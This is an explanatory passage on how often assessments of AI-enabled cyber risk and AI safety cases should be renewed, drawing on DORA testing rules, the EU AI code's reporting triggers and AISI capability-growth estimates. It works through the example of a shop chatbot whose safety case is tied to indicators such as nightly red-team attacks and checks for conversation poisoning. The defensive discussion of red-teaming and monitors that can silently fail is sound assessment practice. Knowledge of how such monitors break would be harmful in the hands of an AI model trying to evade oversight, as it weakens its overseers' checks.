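Judgements about motive should last longer. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale. Cheaper attacks can still change whom they target. A criminal who wouldn't spend £5,000 on hacking a small shop to steal £1,000 of customer data might well spend £100. Assessors gave attacks on the journalists' fact-checking assistant low likelihoods because few people would bother to attack it, and those likelihoods could go out of date as attacks get cheaper.

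In December 2026 the centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies, the centre advises that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That seems right for estimates of how difficult an attack is, but a list of the shop's systems or an account of how its staff handle incidents may still be accurate.

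### How often existing rules require a new look

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets how often banks and other financial firms must test their systems. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, lists tests at least once a year for critical systems and further tests after major changes, upgrades or incidents. Firms that regulators designate must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, which resembles the simulated attacks on Hong Kong's banks. Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires this at least every three years and lets the regulator ask for more or less frequent tests.

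The interval is three years partly because each test takes so much work. According to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26*, an unofficial guide, the testers must spend at least 12 weeks attacking live systems. They then have four weeks to write their report, and the rules allow ten weeks for the defenders' report and for exercises in which both sides go through the attacks together. The whole process can easily last five months, which is longer than AISI's February estimate of the doubling time.

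Certification for AI agents moves faster. The joint scheme from AICPA and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires updates both on a schedule and when circumstances change. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must reassess their overall safety framework at least once a year. They must generally send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must update it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined.

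AISI's two estimates give an idea of how much attackers' AI could improve during each interval:

| Interval | Example | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Technical tests of AI agents | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | Model reports under the EU code | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | DORA tests of critical systems | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
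| 3 years | DORA threat-led tests | 23 times | About 200 times |

Nobody knows whether either trend will last three years, so the last row isn't a forecast. But it shows that a threat-led test can't remain good evidence about attack techniques until the next one. The test also examines whether staff notice an intruder and work well together under pressure. Those abilities change more slowly, so the long interval is easier to defend for them. The yearly tests are meant to catch some of the changes in between.

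The event triggers FMA lists concern the firm's own technology and incidents. They don't include a jump in attackers' capability, although a firm that bases its testing on risk, as DORA requires, could decide to treat that as a trigger. The EU code's broader trigger suits this situation better, because new evidence about attackers can undermine the case for a model even when the model is unchanged. But that trigger depends on the developer noticing the evidence and admitting what it means.

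### Connecting a safety case to live indicators

The shop's safety case argued that the chatbot was safe enough to handle orders for three months. The managers can connect each claim in it to something they measure regularly, and decide in advance what they'll do if the measurement crosses a threshold:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't get customers' data through the chat window | Results of the nightly attacks | One confirmed success | Cut off access to customer records |
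| The shop would notice poisoned conversations before retraining | Days since the last check of a sample | More than 31 | Block retraining |
| The likely attackers are no more capable than the red team | Tests of new open-weight models | A model repeats the red team's best attack without help | Commission a stronger red team |

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim loses its support, and so does every conclusion that depends on it. If the administrator goes on holiday and misses the monthly check, the software blocks retraining and the managers know which part of their argument has failed. The rest of the chatbot can keep working. Deciding on the response beforehand also matters, because managers who first consider it when an alarm goes off during the Christmas rush will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

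The indicators cover only what somebody thought to measure. The shop's safety case left out the suppliers' software, and monitoring the other claims would not reveal that gap. An indicator can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a software update breaks the nightly attacks so that none reaches the chatbot, the log will show no successful attacks. The shop could guard against this by occasionally running the attacks on a copy of the chatbot with a known flaw, to confirm that they still find it.

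### The price of frequent updates

Every change to a test makes the new score harder to compare with the old one. If the shop's red team succeeds on 2% of attempts in March and 6% in September, the chatbot may have got worse, or the testers may have learned better attacks.

AISI keeps the same budget limit for the models it tests so that it can compare results over time, even though this understates what they can do. When it compared open models with earlier ones, it used the 70 of its 96 narrow tasks for which it had historical results. Without the budget limit, models now succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The harder replacement tasks may not stay useful for long either. According to KBY Technologies, Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

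The shop could split its tests in the same way, with 200 attacks that never change and 100 that the testers replace each time. The repeated attacks would show whether the chatbot had changed, and the new ones would show how well it resists current techniques. The administrator should report the rate for each set separately, because developers may fix only the weaknesses that the repeated attacks exploit.

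Frequent updates can also make assessors overreact to the news. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against being too reactive to changes. A manager who read only the headlines about Zero Energy might conclude that any company network was now defenceless, although NCSC cautioned against reading the results that way. If an assessor raises a rating after every alarming story, the ratings will follow press coverage more closely than risk. When a new attack makes the news, the administrator could first try it on a copy of the chatbot. That might take an hour and would provide better evidence than the story.

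Monitoring also creates work for the people who have to respond to alarms. Suppose the shop monitors ten indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After a year of mostly false alarms, the administrator may stop investigating them properly. Constant reassessment would also add to the kind of fatigue the trustSense researchers reported in their healthcare pilot.

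Retesting everything also takes time that the shop could spend fixing what the testers find. The red team's original exercise took 60 hours, so repeating it every quarter would take 240 hours a year. Running it once a year and spending ten hours on new attacks in each of the other three quarters would take 90 hours, which saves 150.
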